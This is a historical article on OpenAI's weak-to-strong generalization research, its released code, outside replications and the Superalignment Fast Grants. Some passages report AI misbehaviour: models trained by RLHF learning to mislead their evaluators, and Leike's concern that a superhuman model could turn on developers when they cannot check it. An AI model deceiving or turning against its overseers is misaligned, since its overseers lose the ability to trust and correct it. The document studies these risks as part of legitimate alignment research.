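# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the academic research on weak-to-strong generalization

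## July to December 2023: OpenAI's plan and the weak-to-strong experiment

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong AI model trained on a weaker model's answers ends up performing better than the weaker model. OpenAI's Superalignment team named the effect in a December 2023 paper. The company had formed the team that July to work on aligning AI systems smarter than people, that is, getting them to do what their developers and users intend. Along with the paper, OpenAI released code for repeating the experiment and opened the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for outside researchers. The team lasted less than a year, but universities and companies have continued to research the problem.

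The weak model in the experiment stands in for people. If AI systems come to do work that people cannot check, some of the human judgements they learn from will be wrong. The systems will be capable of better judgements, but they might just learn people's mistakes. Nobody had a superhuman system to test in 2023, so the OpenAI researchers used pairs of existing models.

### Training on human judgement

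A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. ChatGPT was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Because people cannot rate every answer, developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer, then use its scores in place of human ratings.

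Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. This last step used no new human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

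All of this depends on the contractors' ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, which developers have mostly assumed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review which found that most of the major papers on RLHF did not report how often the raters agreed with one another.

The assumption was reasonable for the chatbots of 2022, but it becomes a problem with harder work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about extending human feedback, Jan Leike drew the problem as a graph. As AI progresses, it can take on harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably judge stays the same. He expected RLHF to start failing past the point where the two lines cross. Two of the OpenAI researchers, Burns and Izmailov (2024), gave an example in a recorded talk, *Weak to Strong Generalization*. A person who cannot program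 asks for some code, gets something that looks fine, and has to give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down with no basis for either. Burns added that OpenAI already needed people who understood programming to rate answers about programming.

Hiring experts only postpones the difficulty, because each expert knows one narrow field. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can rule out heart disease but doesn't know what illness the patient has.

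There is also evidence that ordinary human feedback can teach a model to exploit its raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) includes a control experiment in which the researchers replaced the usual imperfect reward with a perfect one, which a model earned only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness went up, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Under the usual reward, approval had risen much more, and so had the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work. The researchers concluded that the usual reward had led the models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

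### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI published the Superalignment team's founding document, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), on 5 July. In it, Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, wrote that nobody had a way to steer a superintelligent system and that methods relying on human supervision would not scale to one. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but by later accounts it did not keep that promise.

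Leike gave more details three weeks later in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023). The deadline was mid-2027. "Secured to date" meant all the hardware OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had on order. The team had about 20 people, and Leike thought it was unlikely to grow beyond a hundred within the four years, because he expected AI systems to do most of the research.

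OpenAI's plan centred on building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would take over alignment research task by task until it did 99% or 99.9% of the work. With enough hardware, the company could then run it at enormous scale and have it align its own successor, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. One is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing an experiment, running it and looking at the results, which he expected the field to automate in any case. The other is deciding what to investigate, in a subject where even experts disagree about which directions are promising, and his team's job was to automate that.

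Filan objected to Leike that a system able to do this research would have to be clever, inventive, good at planning and good at thinking about misaligned AI, which sounds dangerous. If OpenAI could align such a system, he asked, what would be left for it to solve? Leike replied that the system need not pursue long-term goals, since researchers can give it small, well-defined tasks and combine the results. It also need not be as capable as possible, since it has no market competitors and only has to be useful to OpenAI. That would leave the much harder problem of aligning a vastly smarter and more general system. This is a fair answer about the danger of any single task, but somebody still has to judge whether the work is any good, and Leike himself said that nobody could look through the output of what might amount to millions of virtual workers.

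The team had two approaches to that problem. One was scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI outputs they couldn't judge unaided. For instance, a second model might point out possible bugs in the first one's code, since checking a reported bug is easier than finding it. But people and their AI assistants can check only a sample of a model's outputs, which leaves open how the model behaves on everything else.

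The other line of research was to study that question. Leike told Filan that he had originally hoped to avoid depending on models generalizing to unfamiliar cases, because neural networks do it unreliably and researchers understand it poorly. By July 2023, a new group under Collin Burns was investigating whether researchers could understand it better. In early experiments, the group split existing datasets into easy questions, which a small model got right, and harder ones, then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. By December, the group was using the small model's labels to train the large one.

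### The experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a family of pretrained models that shared GPT-4's general design, the largest being GPT-4 itself. The computing power used for pretraining increased by seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million, from the smallest model to the largest. In the paper, a "GPT-2-level" model is a small member of this family, not the model OpenAI released as GPT-2.

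The researchers began by making the weak teacher. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model on the correct answers in the first half. This model then answered the questions in the second half, and its answers, some of them wrong, became the weak labels. The researchers fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the second-half questions with these weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. They called that version's performance the strong ceiling and treated it as a rough measure of the large model's full ability on the task. Then they tested all three models and compared the scores.

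The student will not necessarily outperform the teacher. Training pushes it to match the weak labels, including their errors, and a student that matched them perfectly would get the same score as the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argues that the student could still do better because a large model has already learned most of what a task requires during pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should have some internal grasp of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. On this view, the weak labels only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for, and labels with many errors may be enough for that.

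To put a number on the outcome, the authors defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 12 points of the 30-point gap between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

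The PGR is a ratio, so it is very sensitive to noise when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one point of noise moves the PGR by 0.5. Computing it also requires correct labels, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement. The researchers checked against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

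### What the student recovered

The first group of tasks consisted of 22 public language datasets covering areas such as ethics, common sense, inference and sentiment. The researchers turned each into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels did well on these tasks. Even with very weak teachers, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Bigger students recovered more, which is encouraging if the aim is to supervise ever bigger models.

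The results were less encouraging on chess, where the model had to find the best move in positions from online puzzles. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could pass 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, the PGR fell as the student grew. Some students with a very weak teacher did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning.

The last task matters most for the plan because RLHF depends on it. Burns and colleagues had the student predict which of two answers people preferred, using the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. They concluded in the 2023 paper that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the 2024 conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,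 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording seems right because the teachers were small language models and the evidence on reward modelling came from one company's data.

### The confidence loss

The authors' best result came from changing what the student trains towards. The usual measure of error in such training is cross-entropy (CE), which is lowest when the student's predicted probability equals the target and grows steeply when the student is confidently wrong. Plain fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the weak labels. The confidence loss adds a second term:

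L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

Here x is a yes-or-no question, and f(x) and w(x) are the probabilities that the student and the weak teacher give to "yes". The first term is the ordinary pull towards the weak label. The second term makes the student more certain of the answer it already favours, using h(x), which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. It starts at 0, so that the student can first learn the task from the weak labels, and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

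If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, which would change its answer to "no". With α at 0.75, the two terms act like a single target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still answers "yes".

The researchers reset the threshold for every batch of questions so that exactly half of the student's answers round to "yes". This assumes that half of the right answers are "yes", which was true of their datasets because they had balanced them. They acknowledged that the method is only practical for tasks with a handful of possible answers. A more fundamental limitation is that the second term doesn't take the correct answers into account, so it helps where the student's leanings are better than the teacher's labels and can backfire where they are worse.

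The confidence loss mostly improved results on the language tasks, raising the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The improvement is smaller if measured from the baseline in the paper's introduction, where plain fine-tuning recovers about half of the gap between a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4. For small students, the new loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Izmailov counted negative results on two or three of the 22 datasets. The loss also did not help on reward modelling.

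Later tests on other models also gave mixed results. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to teach Qwen-14B, an openly available model. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the confidence loss raised the PGR from 46% to 61%. On BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, it lowered the PGR from 4% to −11%, leaving the student worse than its teacher. With a better teacher, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, the same loss raised the PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%. This may be because the GPT-2 labels had barely conveyed the task, so the loss was reinforcing guesses.

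Other methods helped with chess and reward modelling, though no method worked on every task. For chess, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment research in which a small model is used to train a slightly larger one, which is then used to train a still larger one. With two intermediate models between teacher and final student, accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously flattened out. Bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad answers but without preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR.

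### Why the student did not simply copy

The students must have copied some of their teachers' errors, because they agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the gap between the models was large, a student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it continued to fit the weak labels, all during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that point required correct labels, so OpenAI's researchers counted it as cheating.

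The team was surprised that larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did, since a larger model has more capacity to fit anything. Izmailov said in the talk that the team did not fully understand this. Large models may retain their own greater ability despite the errors. Or a small model's mistakes may be odd and hard for a large model to reproduce, in which case the good results are partly due to the kind of mistakes these teachers make.

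Several experiments in the paper's appendix support the second possibility, or at least show how much it matters. The researchers made sets of artificial labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. The student far outperformed its teacher when the errors were random, because it could ignore them, but gained little when they followed a pattern it could easily reproduce. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak teacher's answer to every question, so the student could easily copy it. Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared, with an average PGR of 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the unaltered tasks. This result deserves more attention than its place in an appendix suggests, because a model trained on human writing may find human mistakes quite easy to predict.

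### What the authors left to others

In the team's plan, weak-to-strong generalization was one candidate method for aligning the automated alignment researcher. In his essay on the paper, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike guessed that the first useful automated researcher would be less than four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute above human level. He thought plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of those orders of magnitude, and the fact that judging is easier than doing might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or something else would have to cover the rest. He called these rough guesses with sizeable error bars.

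Leike was also wary of relying on the method alone. Using it on tasks that nobody can check involves a "leap of faith", and a superhuman model would probably know when its developers were taking one, making that a natural moment to turn on them. He preferred to combine the method with other techniques, for example by training a model with scalable oversight and then checking it against a reward model trained from weak labels. The paper's appendix adds an assumption, which the experiment could not test, that pretrained models, however intelligent, have no long-term goals and are not already deceiving the people who train them.

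"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges that future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may imitate a human teacher's errors more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The experiment's tasks also resemble material in the models' pretraining data, while superhuman abilities may not appear in any human text and may be harder to draw out.

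The researchers began to address the problem of familiar material by testing image models. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled photographs with 57% accuracy. The students were built on networks trained on images without labels, so that training could not have included the task. The students still recovered between 42% and 58% of the gap.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also proposed studying settings closer to the future problem, perhaps with eight-year-olds supervising the strongest models, or with tasks that call for long written answers instead of a yes or no. Another proposal was to test whether a reward model trained on weak labels still works when used for reinforcement learning, which is good at finding bad answers that score well. The paper had measured only accuracy. It also proposed developing better methods, and suggested looking for properties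 the right answers should have even when nobody can check them, such as consistency across differently worded versions of a question.

Burns and colleagues also asked for a theory, because they could not explain why the language tasks had gone so much better than reward modelling, or predict which abilities a weak teacher can draw out. They wanted a way to estimate a student's errors without correct labels, since developers of a superhuman system would have only that estimate to help them decide whether to trust it. Most of this work needed no access to GPT-4. The experiment can use any pair of models, one weaker than the other, and needs no human raters, so a university laboratory could afford to run it.

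## December 2023 to 2024: the released code and the case put to academics

Collin Burns presented the experiment to an audience of machine-learning researchers on 9 December 2023, five days before OpenAI published the paper, and used the end of his talk to recruit them. OpenAI was about to release code, he said, along with $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes. (It later cancelled the prizes and moved the money into the grants.)

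Burns complained that alignment theorists were working on the problems future systems will pose without experiments to correct them, while experimenters mostly studied problems that current models already show. He wanted experiments on current models whose results would be qualitatively similar on future ones. His team's first attempt at this was to have a small model supervise a large one.

Two questions from the audience were about weak points in the work. One researcher asked whether the large model would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns took this as a question about prompting, which means asking a model to do a task without fine-tuning it first. He conceded that prompting was competitive for the very largest models, such as GPT-4, though much worse for smaller ones. He expected prompting to break down in future but had no time to explain why. His concession is significant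 because it leaves unclear how much the weak labels add for the models that most resemble future ones.

The other questioner asked how anyone could know that a student had generalized as intended without correct labels to test it on. Burns suggested checking whether the weak labels allow several different generalizations. If they do, and those generalizations disagree about new cases, developers should probably not trust the result. He described this as mostly future work.

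### Five reasons to work on the problem

Burns ended with what he called a "shameless pitch". He said the experiment needs little computing power or preparation, so academics can run it and quickly try again. The work is closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment research he knew of, so newcomers can contribute immediately. He called the problem conceptually interesting, since anyone who studies learning might want to know when a student can outperform its teacher. He also considered it tractable, because his team had barely started and others could do much better. He argued that it is important because superhuman models may arrive sooner than people expect and somebody will have to align them.

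Only the last reason requires any interest in alignment. Burns said people could find the question natural without caring about his motives, and the points about cost, familiarity and easy progress would appeal to any researcher looking for a project. This broad appeal was good for recruiting, but it also risked attracting people who would raise scores on the experiment without asking whether it resembled the future problem. Burns had, however, told the same audience that the set-up itself needed improving.

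### What OpenAI released

The code came out with the paper, in a public repository named openai/weak-to-strong. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. It is a re-implementation of the experiment for yes-or-no questions, and its authors were frank about its condition. In an early version of the README, the file of instructions that comes with the code, they described it as "not well tested" and acknowledged that its settings differed from the paper's. They had seen qualitatively similar results when the teacher was much smaller than the student and they repeated the runs with several random seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices.)

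GPT-4's weights are not public, so outsiders could repeat the design of the experiment but not its headline result. The released code uses eight open models instead. Four are sizes of GPT-2, this time the model OpenAI released under that name, and four are sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. According to comments in the code, the larger Qwen models need many graphics processors. The largest takes about 60 gigabytes of memory on each of eight processors.

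The released code includes five datasets, compared with 22 language datasets in the paper. They cover science questions (SciQ), two kinds of reading comprehension (BoolQ and CosmosQA), the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and Anthropic's collection of human preferences between AI responses. The code leaves out chess and reward modelling, and the preference data only partly makes up for the latter. It shows the model only one of the two conversations that a person compared, and the model has to predict whether that conversation was the preferred one. Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size, which had helped with chess in the paper, would take extra programming because the code does not use each student to label new questions for the next one.

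Users can choose between three loss functions, which measure the error that training reduces. The default, "xent", is plain cross-entropy against the weak labels. "Product" multiplies the student's probability for each answer by the teacher's and rescales the products so they add up to one. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, the products are 0.27 for "yes" and 0.07 for "no", so the student trains towards a "yes" probability of about 0.79.

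The third option, "logconf", is the confidence loss, with some differences from the paper. The weight on the student's own answers reaches 0.5 for every student, regardless of size. It stays at or below 0.05 for the first tenth of training and then jumps to 0.5, which looks like a mistake, since the weight rose gradually in the paper. The code also drops the assumption that half the right answers are "yes" and instead matches the student's share of "yes" answers to the share in each batch's weak labels. This makes the loss usable on unbalanced data, but if the teacher answers "yes" too often, the student will learn to do the same.

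A separate folder has the code for images, in which AlexNet supervises models built on DINO, a family of image networks that Meta trained without labels. The code keeps DINO fixed and trains only a final layer on AlexNet's labels, using 40,000 ImageNet photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. In the README's results, AlexNet scores 56.6%. A small DINO student reaches 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and a larger one reaches 66.6% against 74.0%. These give PGRs of 0.67 and 0.57. The first is higher than any PGR the paper reported for images, so OpenAI's rerun did not quite match its published results.

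The authors had expected to change the code significantly within a week or so, and they did add a more convenient main script. Work seems to have stopped fairly soon after that. Going by the change counts on an outsider's copy, rokosbasilisk's *weak-to-strong-expts*, OpenAI's version had received only about 13 sets of changes. SourcePulse's *weak-to-strong*, an undated page on a site that tracks software projects, lists the repository as both created and last changed a year earlier, so development probably ended in 2024 at the latest. It also lists more than 2,500 stars, which are users' bookmarks. The chess task was missing from the code, and rokosbasilisk had put a chess experiment on a to-do list, along with another family of open models.

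### One run, step by step

The README has an example command for the original script, train_weak_to_strong.py. It sets nine options:

| Option | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| batch_size | 32 | The model's weights change once every 32 questions. The preset learning rates assume this number. |
| max_ctx | 512 | The code drops any text of 512 tokens (word fragments) or more. |
| ds_name | sciq | The questions come from SciQ. |
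| loss | logconf | The student trains with the confidence loss. |
| n_docs | 1000 | There are 1,000 questions for training. |
| n_test_docs | 100 | There are 100 questions for testing. |
| weak_model_size | gpt2-medium | The teacher has about 355 million parameters. |
| strong_model_size | gpt2-large | The student has about 774 million parameters. |
| seed | 42 | The random choices come out the same way each time. |

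SciQ is a multiple-choice dataset, so the code first turns it into yes-or-no questions. It attaches an answer to each question, with a 50% chance of using the right answer and a 50% chance of using one of three wrong ones. The model then judges whether the attached answer is right.

The script then splits the 1,000 training questions in half. GPT-2-medium trains on the first 500 with correct labels, then labels the second 500, giving a probability for each answer rather than a yes or no. One copy of GPT-2-large, the strong ceiling, trains on the second 500 with correct labels. A fresh copy, the strong student, trains on the same questions with GPT-2-medium's labels. The script tests all three models and prints their scores. In the later version of the code, the option for the loss is named transfer_loss, so the command in the README needs a small correction.

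Such a run can confirm that the software works but cannot measure much. With the default two passes through the data, each model is updated only 31 times. With 100 test questions, a score around 70% has a standard error of between four and five percentage points, which could easily be as large as the gap between these two models. The example also doesn't follow the authors' advice to use models of very different sizes and several seeds.

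The newer script, sweep.py, takes a list of models and runs every pairing in which the student is at least as large as the teacher. It trains each model on correct labels once, then reuses it as the teacher in one pairing and the ceiling in another. For GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, it trains five models, while the original script would train nine. A separate notebook draws the charts and computes the PGR, leaving out any pair in which the weak model outperforms the strong one.

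### What a beginner would see

Someone outside OpenAI wrote an online guide to running the released code, aimed at beginners in alignment research who wanted to experiment. It covers renting a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, downloading the code and running the sweep on the two smallest GPT-2 models. Newer versions of the software libraries had already broken the step that saves a trained model, and the guide includes a one-line fix. As Burns had promised, the work was easy to start, and a reader with some patience for the command line could do it on a rented machine without a laboratory.

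The guide's results were weaker. GPT-2 scored 65.0% after training on correct labels, and GPT-2-medium scored 69.9%. With GPT-2 as its teacher, GPT-2-medium scored 65.5%, a gain of half a point over GPT-2 and a PGR of about 0.1. This came from one seed and a SciQ test set of 1,000 questions, so it could easily be noise. The result doesn't contradict the paper, since the README had recommended large gaps. But it qualifies the first of Burns's reasons, because the cheapest version of the experiment barely shows the effect, and the versions that show it clearly need larger models and repeated runs.

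People also came to the topic through reading lists. During AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI safety, sevdeawesome compiled one called *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*. The list starts with OpenAI's paper and already includes follow-up work on image models, data filtering and combining several specialised teachers.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a non-profit group known for its open language models, ran the most thorough of these early outside tests, using code based partly on OpenAI's. Its interpretability team used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The repository had five datasets, but the team used 25, including all 22 from the paper, a second version of SciQ with supporting evidence, and two others. It excluded four of the 25 because the teacher, the student and the ceiling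 were all nearly perfect, leaving no gap to recover.

EleutherAI changed the procedure in two ways that affect how its results compare with OpenAI's. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. It also stopped training each student at the point where it best predicted a separate set of weak labels. Unlike the early stopping in OpenAI's paper, this rule doesn't require correct labels.

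The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 remaining datasets. This was good evidence, though from only one pair of models, that the effect did not depend on OpenAI's private models or on the teacher and student coming from the same family.

The team then tried to improve on plain training and mostly failed. Most of its modifications were meant to give more influence to what it described as the student's prior, a tendency from pretraining to favour the truth over the teacher's habits.

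In the simplest one, the student relabelled its own training questions, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels. If the first student is better than the teacher, its labels should be better too, and a second student that copies them perfectly should do as well as the first. The researchers did this twice in a row and found no consistent improvement.

EleutherAI next changed the loss. An entropy loss, which rewards the student for being more certain without rounding its answers to yes or no, was not convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. Neither was training only on the questions the student felt unsure about. The confidence loss did somewhat better, beating cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests that take the size of the differences into account gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is probably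 because the loss usually helped only a little and did more harm on a few of the other five datasets. EleutherAI pointed out that the confidence loss has little effect at roughly these model sizes in OpenAI's charts, so the result agrees with the paper.

The remaining experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The team trained them on activations from halfway through Llama, with Qwen's answers as the labels. One kind of probe took a vote among the 50 most similar examples, and the other was a logistic regression. The researchers used the probes to answer the test questions directly, to replace the weak labels, and to remove the 10% of training examples where the probe and Qwen disagreed most. All three methods did worse overall than plain training, though they occasionally did better on a single dataset. Changing the settings or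 using a different layer did not help.

From this, EleutherAI suggested that plain training might already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That may be right, but the failed modifications are weak evidence for it, because nearly all of them relied in some way on the student's existing tendencies and could have failed for the same reason. The researchers cautioned that their negative results might not hold for larger models, where OpenAI had found the confidence loss far more effective.

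The study counts against Burns's claim that the area was full of "low-hanging fruit". It tested sensible first ideas at a scale that many university groups can afford, and none of them reliably worked. EleutherAI also concluded that results varied so much between datasets that developers could not assume a method would carry over to a new task. They would have to verify it with some signal more reliable than ordinary human judgement, but researchers study weak supervision because they lack such a signal.

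### What became standard

By publishing working code, OpenAI made one version of the problem the easiest to study, which consists of the paper's three training runs on yes-or-no questions from public datasets, scored by PGR. In 2026, Lang and colleagues tested the confidence loss using GPT-2 and Qwen models on SciQ and BoolQ, all of which are options in the repository. The same year, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the weak-to-strong problem as a research task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

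A shared design makes it easier to notice when a method fails, as in EleutherAI's study. But the results are less comparable than they look, because a PGR computed from accuracy differs from one computed from ROC AUC, and stopping training early can change either.

The code also made some questions much easier to study than others. Its models have two outputs, and its version of the confidence loss works only with two. Anyone who wanted to study long written answers, or whether a reward model trained on weak labels stays reliable under reinforcement learning, had to build most of the experiment from scratch, though Burns and colleagues had asked for work on both. A newcomer who started from the repository would be working on the part of the problem where the paper already had its best results.

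## December 2023 to late 2024: the grants and what they paid for

In his talk on 9 December 2023, Burns promised prizes for the best work building on the team's paper over the following year. Five days later OpenAI announced a single $10 million grant fund, with no prizes. A note above the transcript of the talk records the change.

The note includes no reason for the switch, but grants suited the people Burns was recruiting better than prizes would have. A prize pays only for finished work, so a researcher who has to rent computers or hire a student must first find the money elsewhere, and most entrants never get it back. The switch also weakened the connection with the paper, because the prizes would have put at least $2 million into weak-to-strong generalization, while the grant fund reserved nothing for it.

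### Who paid

In its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI described the programme as a partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, but didn't say how much each would pay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, seems to have done much of the organising. OpenAI listed him first among the 18 people it credited for the announcement, and on his blog, For Our Posterity, he wrote that he was excited to have "made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support.

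The only known figure for Schmidt's share comes from a comment on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post about the grants. The commenter wrote, without citing a source, that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the programme. If this is right, Schmidt paid at least $5 million. The figures Burns gave in his talk five days before the announcement probably already included Schmidt's money, because they came to over $9 million, close to the announced total.

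### Terms for newcomers

Academic laboratories, nonprofit organisations and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Projects would last one to two years, according to the University of Technology Sydney's notice *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*. Graduate students could apply for a one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

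OpenAI required no experience in alignment and wrote that it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time. A specialist in noisy data with a good idea about weak teachers could therefore apply without any publications in alignment. The page for applicants, also called *Superalignment Fast Grants*, described the control of AI systems much smarter than people as "a solvable machine learning problem", which implied that such a specialist already had the relevant skills. Burns had made the same argument in his talk.

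OpenAI meant the application process to be quick. Applicants had until 18 February 2024, a little over nine weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of that date. Government research agencies often take six months or more, by which time a student may have chosen another topic. OpenAI asked for a short main application describing the applicant's background, their concrete plan and why the work mattered for aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Applicants could join several applications for different projects, as long as they mentioned the others.

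Students usually work on whatever their supervisor has money for. The fellowship gave them a stipend and a computing budget, so they could change research topics without asking their supervisor to pay. OpenAI hoped to send the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. It was willing to adjust the arrangement to individual circumstances, and students who needed more computing could apply for an ordinary grant.

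Recipients had few obligations. OpenAI wanted a brief progress email every three months and expected them to make their results public at the end of the grant. Light reporting leaves more time for research, which matters most to individuals and small groups without administrative staff. It also leaves outsiders with little information, since the emails went to OpenAI and the public record is limited to what recipients chose to publish.

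For people new to the field, contact with other researchers may have been worth nearly as much as the money. OpenAI planned to invite the winners to a shared Slack workspace with its own researchers and others working on alignment. There they could exchange ideas and early results, which would otherwise have been hard for a newcomer at a university with no alignment group. OpenAI also planned office hours when recipients could discuss their work with its staff. These plans depended on OpenAI's researchers staying and having time to help, but the company dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, soon after the awards.

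The call for applications reached well beyond the places where alignment research was already common. Research offices at Northwestern University, near Chicago, at the University of Nairobi and in Sydney all passed it on to their staff.

### What OpenAI wanted to fund

OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the research directions in its announcement. It asked whether researchers could understand and control how strong models generalize from weak supervision, a question that covers both the theory and the better training methods that Burns and colleagues had called for.

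The next direction was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. OpenAI suggested using it to build a lie detector for AI, which would have complemented weak-to-strong training. A student model may learn to repeat its teacher's mistake while some part of it still represents the right answer, and a tool that reads the model's internal activations could in principle detect the difference. EleutherAI's probes were a simple version of this idea, but they did not improve on plain training.

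OpenAI also asked for work on scalable oversight, the Superalignment team's other approach. After that came a looser list, which applicants were free to go beyond:

- honesty, or whether a model tells people what it takes to be true;
- chain-of-thought faithfulness, or whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer;
- adversarial robustness, or how well a model holds up against inputs designed to make it fail;
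- evals and testbeds, meaning tests of what models do and settings in which to run them.

A Superalignment Fast Grant therefore doesn't prove that its holder worked on weak-to-strong generalization, and the whole $10 million shouldn't be counted as funding for that problem. The categories also overlap, so a project on supervising a model with easy examples could reasonably have gone under either weak-to-strong generalization or scalable oversight.

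### Fifty awards from 2,700 applicants

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applicants, or about 1.9%, according to *Research Highlight*, an article from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago about one of the recipients. The UK's AI Security Institute was much less selective in a later scheme to which OpenAI contributed, choosing its first 60 grantees from a little over 800 applications.

Even if every applicant had asked for the minimum of $100,000, the requests would have totaled $270 million, or 27 times the fund. The number of applicants probably overstates how many researchers were ready to start, because a short form and no experience requirement will attract people who would not otherwise have applied, including many without a workable plan. But OpenAI could fund so few proposals that it almost certainly turned away some good ones.

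If the company spent the whole $10 million on those 50 awards, the average was $200,000, close to the bottom of the advertised range. A single grant at the $2 million maximum would have left an average of about $163,000 for the other 49, so there can't have been many large ones. It is unclear from the article whether the 50 include student fellows. If the fellowships were additional awards from the same $10 million, the average was lower.

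A $200,000 award can pay for a student or junior researcher for a year or two, with some computing. That is a useful amount for work on the theory of weak-to-strong generalization or for experiments on small open models. It would cover little of the cost of training models near the size of GPT-4, so most recipients must have depended on models that others had already trained.

### Awards for theory

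OpenAI announced the grants before awarding them, so the announcement names no recipients, and the company does not appear to have published a full list since. Public information about the awards comes from university news pages and from papers whose authors thank OpenAI for funding. These sources point to six awards, assuming each paper reflects a separate one.

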